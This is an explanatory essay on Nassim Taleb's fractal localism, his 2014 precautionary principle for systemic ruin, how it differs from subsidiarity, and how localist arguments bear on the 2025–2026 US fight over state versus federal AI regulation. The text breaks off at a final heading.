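# Taleb's fractal localism and the case against centralized AI governance

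## What is fractal localism, and why does Taleb think scale matters in politics?

Fractal localism is the view that politics has many nested levels between the individual and humanity (family, neighborhood, town, region, nation), and that each level needs rules suited to its size. A rule that works well for a family may ruin a country. The view comes from Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a Lebanese-American writer on probability and former options trader best known for *The Black Swan* (2007), on rare events with extreme consequences, and *Antifragile* (2012), on things that gain from disorder. Similar arguments for keeping decisions close to the people they affect now appear in disputes over who should govern artificial intelligence.

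In mathematics, a fractal is a shape whose parts resemble the whole at every magnification. Taleb borrows mainly the idea of layers, with groups inside larger groups, which are inside still larger ones. His point is that most political rules do not repeat from one layer to the next.

### From a saying to an unfinished treatise

The shortest statement of fractal localism is a saying that Taleb quotes in *Skin in the Game* (2018) and credits to the brothers Geoff and Vince Graham. The speaker is a libertarian at the federal level, a Republican at the state level, a Democrat at the local level, and a socialist with family and friends. Taleb uses it to argue against placing everyone on a single line from left to right. Someone can want generous sharing among people who know each other and reject it from Washington without being inconsistent.

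Taleb bases his claim that sharing depends on size on the work of Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her research on commons, which are resources such as pastures, fisheries and forests that many people use together. The standard worry about a commons is that each user takes a little too much, because the gain is private and the damage falls on everybody. Taleb credits Ostrom with finding that communities below a certain size protect the commons anyway. *'Skin in the Game' by Nassim Nicholas Taleb* (2020), a reader's summary of the book, draws the conclusion Taleb intends, that a socialist society may be possible, but only while it stays small.

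Ostrom reports in *Reformulating the Commons* that many self-governing local communities managed their resources well over long periods, while others let forests and inshore fisheries run down. She was arguing against the conventional theory, which predicted that users could never organize themselves. Her findings support Taleb against anyone who thinks sharing always fails, but they don't guarantee that a small, self-governing community will succeed.

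Taleb then tried to turn the saying into a system. The Twitter thread *Principles of Politics under Complexity* (September 2018) seems to be the forerunner. By March 2019 there was an unpublished draft called "Fractal Localism", which also circulated as "Multiscale Localism" and, in another version, as "Scala Politica". Later that year Taleb renamed it "Principia Politica", and by December 2019 it was in its fourth draft, still unpublished. He probably kept revising it, since a review from January 2021 quotes a principle that the December 2019 draft lacks. He does not seem to have turned it into a finished book. *Nassim Nicholas Taleb's Home Page* lists five volumes "so far" in his main series, the fifth being *Skin in the Game*, and does not include *Principia Politica* among them.

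The draft's first principle, which a blogger quotes in *Principle 1* (2019), is that several tangible layers lie between "the concrete individual and the abstract collective". It repeats the Graham saying with an extra level, socialist in the commune and communist in the family. Taleb concludes that the debate between nationalists and globalists is badly framed, because each side ignores every layer except its favorite. In a later draft, which plantimals quotes in *fractal localism*, he opposes "abstract universalism".

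Taleb illustrates the principle with a giant. If a person doubled in height and kept the same proportions, the soles of their feet would have four times the area but their body would weigh eight times as much, so their bones would bear twice the pressure. A human that large would need different legs and would look something like an elephant. By the same reasoning, a country can't just be a town with more people in it. Taleb adds that the right scale has to be found by observation, and that we can learn little about the right scale for one kind of thing from the right scale for another. So the principle gives us a reason to study how large a town or a state can safely grow, but it doesn't provide a figure.

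### Who pays for a mistake, and who notices it

Much of Taleb's case rests on skin in the game, which means sharing the harm if your decision turns out badly. A mayor who closes the wrong bridge gets stuck in the traffic and meets angry drivers at the grocery store, while an official in a distant capital does neither. In *Skin in the Game*, Taleb describes bureaucracy as a way to separate people from the consequences of their actions, and argues that a centralized system needs people who are shielded in this way. Kling, reviewing the book for Econlib, quotes Taleb's conclusion that we should decentralize to have "fewer of these immune decision makers".

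Errors are also easier to see up close. Taleb argues that people can get away with more nonsense about an economy than about a drain. Residents of a town can check whether the drain works, but hardly anyone can check a claim about what a national policy did to growth, because too many other things changed at the same time.

Both arguments are good when the effects of a decision stay within the town. A mayor shares the harm that falls on the town. But if the town's sewage flows downstream, the mayor has no more skin in the game than the distant official, and the people who can see the damage don't vote in the town.

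Small units can also fail one at a time. Taleb doubts that individuals learn much from their own or other people's mistakes. In a passage Kling quotes, he says that the system learns instead, by selecting those less prone to a kind of mistake and eliminating the others. If a town adopts a foolish pension scheme and goes broke, its neighbors take note, and the region ends up with better pensions. This is learning from local harm, meaning damage that stays within one unit so that the others survive. It is hard on the people in the bankrupt town, and it works only if the neighbors are intact and paying attention.

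### When harm grows faster than size

Taleb's most mathematical reason concerns size itself. In *On the Difference Between a Large Stone and a Thousand Pebbles*, a draft chapter of *Antifragile*, Taleb (2012) retells a rabbinical story about a king who swears to crush his son with a large stone, thinks better of it, and keeps his oath by having servants break the stone up and pelt the boy with the pieces. The pieces weigh as much as the stone but do far less harm. Taleb's other example is that crashing a car into a wall once at fifty miles an hour does more damage than crashing it ten times at five. The energy of a crash rises with the square of the speed, so the single fast crash releases ten times the energy of the ten slow ones combined. Taleb calls a thing fragile when doubling the blow more than doubles the harm.

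The same idea can be applied to governments. If the harm from a mistake equals the square of the size of the unit that makes it, a unit of size 10 loses 100. Ten units of size 1 lose only 10 in total, even if every one of them makes the mistake. Splitting up the large unit therefore reduces the harm by 90% without improving anyone's judgment.

That result needs several assumptions, and none of them is automatic:

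- Harm must grow faster than size. If it were merely proportional to size, the ten small units would lose exactly what the large one loses. Where size brings savings, as with a flood barrier that protects a whole coast, they would lose more.
- Small units must not err much more often. At ten times the frequency, the advantage disappears.
- Division must be cheap. If each unit needs its own inspectors at a cost of 10, the ten units pay 100 for inspectors and lose 10, the single unit pays 10 and loses 100, and the two arrangements tie.
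- The harm must stay where it starts. Connect the ten units so that they fail together as a single body, and they lose 100, whatever the map shows.

The last assumption matters most, because the example is about local harm and doesn't apply to systemic harm, which spreads from one unit to the rest.

It is also unclear whether governments have such a curve, since nobody has drawn one for states as engineers can for car crashes. Taleb's political evidence consists of comparisons. In remarks that a libertarian blogger reproduces in *Nassim Taleb Takes a Shot at Libertarianism*, he says that Singapore and China have similar governments and that this form of government works better at a small scale than at a large one. But the two countries also differ in wealth, history, trade and much else. He also makes the modest claim that no one can rule out size and centralization as the main reason the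 Soviet system collapsed. These comparisons make Taleb's view plausible, but they are far from establishing a square law.

Taleb concedes in the December 2019 draft that centralization shows early success. This fits the story of the stone, because small shocks do a large unit little harm. It can look healthy for years, perhaps healthier than its divided neighbors, until a large shock arrives. But the concession also makes the theory difficult to test, because a defender can always say that a successful central government has not yet had its large shock. To test the claim, a critic would need to decide in advance how long "early" lasts.

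### The minority rule

Size also affects whose preferences win. The minority rule is Taleb's claim that a small, inflexible group can set the standard for everyone when the rest can comply with little trouble. *The Most Intolerant Wins*, a chapter of Taleb's *Skin in the Game*, uses lemonade as its leading example. By Taleb's figures, fewer than three in a thousand US residents keep kosher, yet almost all drinks on sale are kosher. People who keep kosher will never drink non-kosher drinks, while everyone else will drink either kind, so it is simpler for a manufacturer to make only kosher ones. Taleb thinks three or four percent of a population can be enough to set the standard.

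He attaches two conditions. The minority must be spread evenly, since a group that lives in its own district with its own shops has no effect outside it. Compliance must also be cheap. If kosher lemonade cost ten times as much as ordinary lemonade, the rule would fail except perhaps in very rich neighborhoods.

Taleb uses renormalization, a technique from physics, to explain how the preference spreads from a household to a whole country. Renormalization treats a small group as a single unit with one choice, then repeats the step one level up. For example, a daughter eats only food free of genetically modified ingredients, so her family of four does too. The family goes to a barbecue with three other families, and the hosts cook something all sixteen people can eat. The local grocer notices the demand, and then the wholesaler does too.

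Taleb makes this argument without mathematics, but a simple calculation can illustrate it. If three in every hundred people are inflexible and scattered at random, and every group of four adopts the choice of any inflexible member, about 11 percent of the groups follow the minority. When those groups merge in fours under the same rule, the share rises to 39 percent, then to 86 percent at the next step, and above 99.9 percent once each group holds 256 people. In a model this simple, any minority share above zero eventually prevails if the groups keep merging. In practice, cost and clustering stop the minority's choice from spreading this way.

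Borders also affect where the minority rule takes hold, which gives Taleb an argument for federations. Suppose the rule prevails wherever the minority reaches 3 percent, and five states of equal population have minorities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percent. The rule prevails in three of them. If all five merge, the minority makes up 3 percent of the combined population, so the rule prevails everywhere. Taleb directs this argument at intellectuals who opposed Britain's exit from the European Union, and he thinks it explains why the United States works so well.

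The example depends on where the average falls, though. With minorities of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5 percent, the average is 2.6, and a merger would free the two states that had been under the rule. Keeping states separate preserves variety, which is useful if one wants some places to escape any given mistake, but it doesn't reliably leave fewer people living by a minority's standard. A political border also doesn't help much if suppliers ignore it. A drinks company that sells in all five states may still find it simplest to make the same lemonade for all of them.

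### Is liberty an exception to scale?

A localist blogger, reviewing the draft in *On Nassim Taleb's Principia Politica* (2021), found what looks like a contradiction. Taleb says that a person may be a libertarian nationally and a socialist at home, but in another chapter he says that liberty is scale-invariant, meaning that it holds equally at every size. The reviewer argues that if the first claim is right, the second must be wrong, because a community may restrict its members in ways that no nation should. The reviewer's reason is that moving to the next town is much easier than leaving a country, so a bad local government risks losing its residents.

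Taleb replies in the December 2019 draft by separating rights, which generalize, from relations, which do not. On a natural reading, the right not to be robbed is the same against a cousin, a town council or a ministry, while the money and time people owe one another depends on how closely they live together. Taleb had made a similar point in *Skin in the Game*. In a passage that Moros copies out in notes on the book, Taleb's "silver rule", not to treat others as you would not want them to treat you, applies at every scale, from individuals up to countries. A duty to share does not apply so widely. Rights and relations fit together in one of Taleb's own examples, a cooperative apartment building in New York, whose coercive rules bind people who chose to join.

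Socialism in the commune is a relation and the freedom to stay out of the commune is a right, so the two don't flatly contradict each other. The reviewer has a stronger objection to another of Taleb's principles, that neither a minority nor a majority should be able to impose its preferences on others. Any town that votes on anything lets a majority do that. The distinction between rights and relations does not settle whether a ban on loud music after ten violates a right or is one of the terms of living next door. The cooperative is also an easy case, because its members could have lived somewhere else. Children can't choose their town, and poor tenants often can't either. If a town stops people from leaving, someone has to overrule it, usually someone at a higher level.

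### How subsidiarity differs

Fractal localism is easy to confuse with subsidiarity, the principle that a decision belongs to the lowest level of authority able to handle it adequately. The classic statement is Pope Pius XI's encyclical *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931), which calls it "an injustice and at the same time a grave evil" to hand a larger body what smaller ones can do for themselves (quoted in CAPP-USA's *Subsidiarity in the Age of AI*). Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union turns the principle into a legal test. Except in areas where only it can act, the Union may act only if the member states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim themselves, whether centrally, regionally or locally, and the Union can achieve it better because of the action's scale or effects.

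Subsidiarity allows tasks to move up as well as down. When lower levels lack the competence to handle a problem, CAPP-USA regards action from above as the principle "functioning correctly", and gives cross-border surveillance networks as an example. The higher level also has a duty to help the lower ones. Critics object that towns without money or expertise will pass every hard question upward. CAPP-USA takes this risk seriously and answers that higher authorities should pay to train local officials and fund local ethics boards.

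Subsidiarity and Taleb's localism differ when a central agency has better experts than any town. Under subsidiarity, that expertise is a reason to give the agency the job, and a decisive one if the towns can't do it adequately. Taleb would ask who suffers if the experts are wrong, and whether the mistake would reach every town at once. He would accept ten mediocre town offices if their failures stayed separate. Subsidiarity is also a rule for assigning tasks, morally based on human dignity, whereas Taleb expects the right political philosophy itself to change from one level to the next. The two views are closest on harm that no small unit can contain. Here Taleb, too, would turn to the central government, but he would reserve its interventions for cases of necessity, "mostly to prevent systemic effects", according to his remarks in *Nassim Taleb Takes a Shot at Libertarianism*.

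## Which risks does Taleb leave to the central government?

Principle XI of the December 2019 draft of *Principia Politica* makes an explicit exception to localism. It gives the central government a mainly precautionary role, limited to tail events (rare events with extreme consequences). Schools, pensions and parking rarely produce tail events, so the principle appears to leave them to lower levels of government.

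An article in the online magazine The Umlaut uses Texas to show why Taleb needs the exception. If Texas allowed a genetically modified plant that cross-bred with the world's food crops and made them inedible, people everywhere would go hungry because of a decision that only Texans had made.

### Lawsuits before regulation

Taleb prefers courts to regulators for most harms. In a passage from *Skin in the Game* that David Gordon quotes in The Austrian's *Global Elites Have No Skin in the Game* (2018), Taleb names two ways to protect citizens from powerful corporations. One is regulation, which he thinks restricts freedom and leads to "another predation, this time by the state". The other is legal liability, which lets people sue those who harm them. He admires the common law of the English-speaking countries because judges built it from the bottom up, by trial and error. The December 2019 draft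 also favors liability after the fact and reserves advance regulation for systemic harms that courts cannot handle.

Liability is a form of skin in the game that courts enforce. In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, Taleb and Sandis (2013) describe exposure to harm as a filter that removes reckless risk-takers.

Lawsuits fail as a filter when a company can do more damage than it can pay for. A company worth $1 billion that does $100 billion of damage can pay for 1% of it at most. Its owners lose the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $100 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them no reason to avoid the larger disaster. After a catastrophe, there may also be no court to sue in. But a harm can be too big for the courts without being systemic. If a dam bursts and bankrupts its owner, the victims go unpaid, though the damage stays in one valley.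 On a literal reading of the draft, the central government would have no role in this case, and the valley or its region would have to inspect the dam.

### What counts as systemic

Taleb had worked out the theory behind the exception five years earlier with the philosopher Rupert Read, the mathematician Raphael Douady, and Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam of the New England Complex Systems Institute. Their 2014 paper, *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, proposed a "non-naive" precautionary principle.

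Under looser versions of the precautionary principle, governments should hold back whenever an action might do serious damage. Critics usually object that almost any action might. LSE's *Risky Business*, an article on the principle, credits the 2014 version with avoiding this problem by separating systemic, global risks from local ones. Under that version, anyone who proposes an action that could cause systemic ruin must first show with near-certainty that it is safe. Ruin here means a loss from which the system cannot recover, such as the extinction of a species. All other actions are judged by ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

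So a risk doesn't qualify for central control just because it is frightening. Critics had asked whether we should also take precautions against the Loch Ness monster, since nobody has proved it doesn't exist. Taleb and his coauthors answer that the monster's harm would be confined to the lake.

They also sort risks by how their sizes are distributed. Human weight has "thin tails" because no adult weighs as much as ten average adults, so no individual affects the total much. Wealth has "fat tails", and one person can own more than the poorest two billion. When harm has fat tails, a single event can outweigh all the others combined. Connections between places tend to fatten the tails, because accidents that would have averaged out start to trigger one another, as bank failures did in 2008. The principle covers only harm that is both systemic and fat-tailed. Fat-tailed harm that stays local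 calls for rigorous risk management, which a town or region could do.

### Why small risks of ruin add up

A gambler who takes a small chance of losing everything will probably keep his money tonight. If he plays every night, he will eventually lose it all and have nothing left to bet, so he can't win it back. Taleb and his co-authors apply this reasoning to societies.

If the chance of ruin in any year is *p*, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of ruin during that time is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a yearly chance of 1%, the chance of ruin is about 63% over a century and about 95% over three centuries. Officials who approve the risk every year because 1% is small will probably destroy the country within a century, even though each decision looks reasonable on its own.

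The paper concludes from this that we must treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable. That is a stronger claim than the arithmetic supports, because ruin becomes inevitable only if the risk recurs and doesn't shrink too fast. If a society runs a 1% yearly risk for ten years and then stops, its total risk is just under 10%. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never reaches 2%. The argument therefore works best against practices that people mean to continue indefinitely, or against a habit of approving one gamble after another. The paper also addresses this habit, arguing that whatever reasoning made the first "one-off" risk acceptable will make the next one acceptable too.

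### Why a clean record does not reassure

The absence of disaster so far is weak evidence of safety. A society with a 1% yearly chance of ruin has a 37% chance of surviving a century, and its record would then look the same as that of a society that had faced no risk. If ruin does come, the evidence arrives too late to help anyone. The 2014 paper's example from finance is what economists called "the great moderation", the calm in economic data from the 1980s onward that misled people who relied on it until the crash of 2008.

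On this view, doubt about the science strengthens the case for caution. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) compare such doubt to doubting a pilot's skill, which is a reason to get off the plane while you still can. By the same logic, someone who distrusts climate models should want more caution about the climate, since a bad model can underestimate the danger.

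If past safety proves little, people need another way to tell a ruinous risk from an ordinary one. The 2014 paper proposes examining how a system is connected, because analysts can often establish whether harm could spread through it without knowing what the harm would be. The paper also relies on nature's record, because the Earth has come through trillions of small variations over three billion years and a new technology has no comparable history.

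### Why crops and not reactors

Taleb and his coauthors illustrate the test with two technologies. They want severe limits on genetically modified crops, and they would decide about nuclear power case by case.

They object to genetically modified crops because nobody can confine them. Modified plants breed with wild ones, and no one can then separate the two. Farmers also plant the same few varieties over huge areas. In 2014, almost 90% of the corn and 94% of the soybeans in the United States were genetically modified, so an unnoticed flaw would have reached nearly everyone. Traditional breeding also changes plants, but slowly and in one place at a time, and a harmful variety tends to die out before it spreads far.

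A nuclear accident can be terrible for the region around it. But scientists have studied radiation closely, and the damage from a single plant is much smaller than global. That makes a cost-benefit analysis meaningful, provided the people who carry it out are careful and the public can trust them. The exemption depends on quantity. The authors would apply the precautionary principle to nuclear energy on a large enough scale, and they worry about waste that stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. They do not say how many reactors would be too many. (The paper discloses that an American nuclear industry body had paid Taleb for lectures on risk in 2011.)

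When a reader asked the statistician Andrew Gelman about the paper, he wrote that he didn't agree with everything Taleb writes but was "generally sympathetic to his perspective" (Gelman, 2015). Jay Manifold, an admirer of Taleb's, was less convinced about genetically modified crops. In *Po nan Jwèt la*, a review of *Skin in the Game*, Manifold (2018) borrows the science writer Matt Ridley's line that genetic engineering is "a method, not a category". Many modified crops need less pesticide, and Manifold thinks a critic should object to a particular trait of a particular plant.

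The objection has force, because the paper does more to show that modified genes can spread than that their spread would be ruinous. A gene could turn up in every cornfield on Earth and do little harm there. Taleb and his co-authors expect biologists to tell them to leave biology alone, and they reply that nobody asks a probabilist who studies roulette whether he is a carpenter. That reply justifies their reasoning about repeated risks, but it takes a biologist to judge whether modified crops could cause ruin in the first place.

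### Barriers that leave room for local choice

The 2014 paper refers only to "policy makers" and doesn't specify which level of government should apply the principle. The link to the central government comes from Principle XI. Still, one of the paper's recommendations fits localism closely. Where harm could spread, the preferred response is to set up boundaries that contain it, which would "enable local decision-making and exploration with only local harm". Quarantine lines and firewalls between banks are examples of such boundaries. Where no boundary is possible, the paper recommends a careful analysis of the global harm before anyone acts.

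They are wary of governments that do more than this, because officials may mistake a local harm for ruin and overreact. They compare this to dangerous surgery for a benign growth. Even when the threat is real, a new program to fight it may create new systemic risks, so removing the cause is often wiser than adding a remedy. The paper also lists "top-down engineered" among the marks of a ruinous risk. By that standard, a central government that imposes one untested design on the whole country would be a source of the danger it is supposed to prevent under Principle XI.

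### Whose survival comes first

Taleb ranks the things that can be ruined, putting the survival of larger units before that of smaller ones. According to Manifold's review, a figure in *Skin in the Game* shows six levels, from smallest to largest: you; your family, friends and pets; your tribe; a wider tribe that you define for yourself; humanity; and the ecosystem. Resilience's *Ruin is forever (revisited)* (2018) quotes Taleb's reason from a draft of the book: "I have a finite shelf life; humanity should have an infinite duration."

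The ranking gives a larger unit priority only when that unit's survival is at stake, so it doesn't give a nation any say in a town's parking rules. Manifold disputes putting the ecosystem at the top, arguing that it is neither unique nor irreplaceable and that protecting it matters only as far as people want it protected. Most disputes about precaution don't depend on whether Manifold is right, because anything that destroyed the ecosystem would also destroy humanity.

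A choice that is sensible for one person can be disastrous for the group. In *COVID-19*, an extract from their paper on the ethics of precaution, Taleb and Norman (2020) write, "Precautionary decisions do not scale." Early in an epidemic, a healthy young person is more likely to die in a car accident than from the virus, so changing plans because of the virus seems irrational. But if everyone reasons this way, the virus spreads, the hospitals fill up, and the same young person may be unable to get treatment for a burst appendix.

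Suppose each infected person infects two others. After ten rounds, a single case has led to 2,046 more. If one infection in a thousand is fatal, someone who avoids being that first case lowers their own risk of death by only a tenth of a percentage point but saves about two other lives, mostly among strangers, assuming those people would not have caught the virus from someone else.

John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist at Stanford, and his colleagues compared the risk of dying from the coronavirus with the risk of driving to work. For people under 65 in most of the badly hit places they studied, the daily risk equaled that of driving 13 to 101 miles. In their 2020 forecasting paper, Taleb and colleagues answer that car accidents are not contagious. If a thousand more people than usual have died, the cause is almost certainly the epidemic, whatever each person's risk was.

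Taleb and Norman ask individuals to practice "systemic precaution at the individual and local scale". They do not conclude that a central authority must take over. So individuals and local groups can do much of the work of precaution, even when the danger is to everyone.

### The pandemic note of January 2020

On January 26, 2020, Taleb and two of his 2014 co-authors applied the principle to an ongoing outbreak. China had restricted travel for tens of millions of people, and the new virus had already reached many other countries. In *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens*, Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb (2020) argued that estimates of the virus's spread and death rate were probably too low. They reasoned that air travel had made the world more connected than in earlier epidemics, that a few "superspreaders" cause many of the cases and are easy to miss in a small sample, and that deaths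 lag behind infections.

"Systemic Risk of Pandemic via Novel Pathogens – Coronavirus: A Note", which Taleb co-wrote in January 2020, called for early limits on mobility while little was known about the virus. It also called for sharp cuts in contact between people, through boundaries around whole communities and changes in social behavior, and for communities to monitor themselves for cases. It predicted that isolating cases and tracing contacts one by one would break down once infections were widespread.

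The note calls for action at several scales without assigning tasks to levels of government, but the measures suggest a rough division. Households can see fewer people, neighborhoods can watch for symptoms and help the sick stay home, and a town can cancel its festival. They can do all this without the national government, unless national law forbids it. Closing a boundary is harder because it requires control of the roads, which an island may have but a suburb does not. Limits on international travel usually need a national government, since a single open airport can undermine restrictions at all the others.

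COVID-19 killed millions of people but came nowhere near ending humanity. Taleb and his co-authors had already written that humanity would very probably survive any single pandemic, and that the danger lay in repeated exposure as the world grew more connected. So the outcome doesn't refute their claim about ruin, but it couldn't have confirmed it either.

### What caution costs

Philosophers have long criticized the precautionary principle. In the encyclopedia entry *Precautionary Principle (version 2)*, Munthe (2020) recalls that the ethical debate began with "skepticism and scorn". A common objection is that people who apply the principle count the harm an action might do but ignore the benefits lost by not acting.

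An article in The New Atlantis gives two examples of harm from precaution. One is Japan, which shut down most of its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Three economists argue that this raised the price of electricity, so people could afford less heating. Manifold adds that the evacuation killed 1,600 people and the radiation killed none. These harms are serious, but they are evidence against a looser kind of precaution than Taleb's. The 2014 paper leaves decisions about a single nuclear plant to cost-benefit analysis and warns that overreacting to a local risk usually does more harm than good.

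The second example is more relevant. Jay Bhattacharya, then a professor of medicine at Stanford, called the response to COVID-19 a "catastrophic misapplication of the precautionary principle", because officials ignored the harm done by their own policies. Taleb can't call the pandemic a local risk, since he and his co-authors had applied the principle to pandemics themselves. In their January note, they admitted that reducing mobility would do some harm, but said that failing to act would eventually mean losing everything.

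This answer rests on the claim that the harm from ruin has no upper bound. In the 2014 paper, Taleb and colleagues measure harm by how much an event destroys and for how long. If the destruction lasts forever, the harm is infinite, and so is the expected harm at any probability above zero. The benefits of an action are finite, so they can never outweigh it. Taleb and colleagues therefore reject the argument that modified crops could prevent famine, comparing it to urging poor people to play Russian roulette for money. They add that bad policy causes most hunger and that ordinary vitamin supplements could replace "golden rice", a variety modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency. This second point is a cost-benefit argument, and it would fail if there were no good alternative.

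The loss from ruin is infinite only if humanity's future is infinite. If humanity can expect another million years, a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin is an expected loss of a thousandth of a year, or about nine hours. A large enough benefit could outweigh that. Ruin would still deserve enormous weight, but its probability would matter too.

Treating ruin as an infinite cost also gives no guidance when both choices risk ruin. If a new technology has a small chance of destroying civilization, and so does going without it, both choices have an infinite expected cost and the principle can't rank them. Taleb and his coauthors prefer removing a danger to adding a remedy, which settles some of these cases because people can stop doing what causes the danger. That preference doesn't help with an asteroid, which only a new intervention could deflect.

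## How are localism and subsidiarity used against centralized AI governance?

Taleb has talked about AI mainly as an investor. In January 2025, Nvidia's shares plunged after DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, demonstrated a cheaper way to develop AI. Taleb called the fall "very little" considering the risks in the industry, Fortune (2025) reported. In February 2026 he warned that the rally in AI stocks depended on too few companies and that software firms could go bankrupt, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End?*. That October he argued that pioneers rarely profit from the technologies they start. InternetUA's *Насім Талеб про пастку фондового ринку та наївні інвестиції в ШІ* (2026) gives his example of Apple, which practically founded the personal computer market and later came close to bankruptcy. (Taleb advises Universa Investments, a hedge fund that offers protection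 against market crashes, so he has a professional interest in such warnings.)

Taleb has also warned about ChatGPT's errors, as U.Today reported in *"Black Swan" Author Nassim Taleb Issues Crucial ChatGPT Warning* (2024). He came closest to discussing AI governance in a 2025 conference talk, where he mentioned AI's effect on professional jobs and argued that nobody can engineer systems from the top down. But that argument was general advice, in a talk that also covered debt and the balance of world power.

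A search found no statement by Taleb on AI regulation or on AI as a possible cause of catastrophe, though he may have made one somewhere, since he posts often on X. It also found no one who cites Taleb in arguing about who should govern AI. The closest match was *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (Häggström, 2026), which quotes Taleb's remark that a Stone Age forecaster could not predict the wheel without already knowing how to make one. The paper compares this remark with a philosopher's argument that forecasts of smarter-than-human AI are baseless because nobody can say how to build it. That dispute is about prediction, not about whether a town or a nation should write the rules. So the localist case against centralized AI governance comes from other people, even where their reasoning resembles Taleb's.

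### The arguments for keeping rules local

In 2020 Stefaan Verhulst and Mona Sloane, then both at New York University, gave the name "AI Localism" to the rules that cities and communities make for AI in their own area. One example is San Francisco's 2019 ban on the use of facial recognition by its police and other city departments. Verhulst and Sloane's main argument is that an AI system's effects depend on where and how people use it. Officials close to the people affected see those effects sooner and understand the trade-offs better, so they should have a say in the rules.

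The first premise is plainly true of a street-corner camera. It is much less true of training a large model, because a town has no special knowledge of that stage, which happens before anyone knows where people will use the model.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argues from accountability. Its June 2026 statement, *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*, objects to a draft federal law that would take away the states' power over AI development. Oversight would pass largely to a federal government that, in the group's view, has repeatedly failed to enact meaningful protections. The reasoning seems to be that voters can hold officials responsible only for what those officials have the power to do. State legislators have used their power over AI and Congress mostly hasn't, so moving that power to Congress would leave voters relying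 on officials who haven't acted. This argument depends on Congress remaining idle, so a federal law that imposed real duties would weaken it.

In 1932 US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Applied to AI, the argument is that nobody yet knows which rules work, so states can try different ones. A bad rule would do only local harm, and other states could copy the rules that succeeded.

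Colorado shows how hard it is to let such an experiment run. Its legislature passed a broad AI law in 2024 and postponed it until June 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the US Justice Department went to court over it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Because the original law never took effect, other states could not learn from it whether it would have protected anyone.

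Taleb worries about central officials in general because their mistakes reach every town at once. A related worry is capture, in which an industry gains control of its own regulator. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Public Citizen's counsel, J.B. Branch, hints at capture when he calls the federal draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". The argument is that a country is safer with several regulators than with one, since any regulator can be captured or wrong.

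Suppose companies have a 50% chance of capturing any regulator they lobby. With one national regulator, there is a 50% chance that the whole country lives under captured rules. With ten independent regional regulators, the chance that companies capture all ten is one in 1,024. On average, half the population lives under captured rules in both cases, but with ten regulators, at least one region almost certainly has uncaptured rules that the others can compare with their own. This benefit shrinks if the same companies take the same model bill to all ten regions, because the outcomes are no longer independent. A state legislature with a small staff may also be easier to capture than Congress.

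### The fight over state AI laws in the United States

Americans have been arguing since 2025 about preemption, in this case whether federal law should override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, proposed the removal. Tennessee had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had also asked Congress to drop the moratorium.

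Subsidiarity gives a clear reason to reject this moratorium, which would have stopped states from regulating AI without giving that job to a higher level of government. A libertarian might still defend the moratorium as a way to keep every level of government out of AI, and Taleb's preference for lawsuits over regulators lends that defense some support. But this is an argument against regulation itself, whether by a town or by Washington.

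Republican lawmakers were soon circulating new preemption language, Quinlan (2025) reported in November in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. He directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. According to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), California had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, so it had the most to lose.

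Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. EPIC made a similar objection in July 2026, after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement. The FTC argued that a federal regulatory scheme overrides a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. Both objections concern who has the authority to centralize and leave open whether centralizing would be wise. Even if localists won on both points in court, Congress could still override state laws by passing a statute.

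Some of the firmest resistance has come from the right. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Chip Roy, a conservative congressman from Texas, calling federal preemption a "non-starter", and describes activists on both left and right who want far-reaching state rules. This alliance would probably appeal to Taleb, who objects to placing everyone on one line from left to right. It may be fragile, however. Committed federalists would still have reason to oppose preemption if the federal rules were strict, but people who oppose it because those rules would be too weak would not.

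### The patchwork objection

The main reply to the states is that companies would face a patchwork of laws. The Washington Examiner reports that many in the industry want preemption for this reason, and that Trump officials want it to help innovation.

The cost of complying with different state laws falls hardest on small companies. If each state's law cost $200,000 a year to comply with, fifty different laws would cost $10 million. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual sales, but all the revenue of a company with $10 million. States can remove much of this burden by exempting small developers.

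Large companies may not have to pay for compliance fifty times either. If one way of working satisfies every state, a developer can follow the strictest law everywhere, much as Taleb's drinks manufacturer makes only kosher lemonade. That keeps compliance costs down, but under this minority rule California could end up setting the standard for Texans, who have no vote there. A localist should find this more troubling than the legal fees. It also gives Texans a reason to prefer regulation by Congress, where they have representatives.

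Preemption is most clearly justified when obeying one state's law means breaking another's. A court or Congress could settle such a conflict without overriding every state law on the subject.

### A ceiling or a floor

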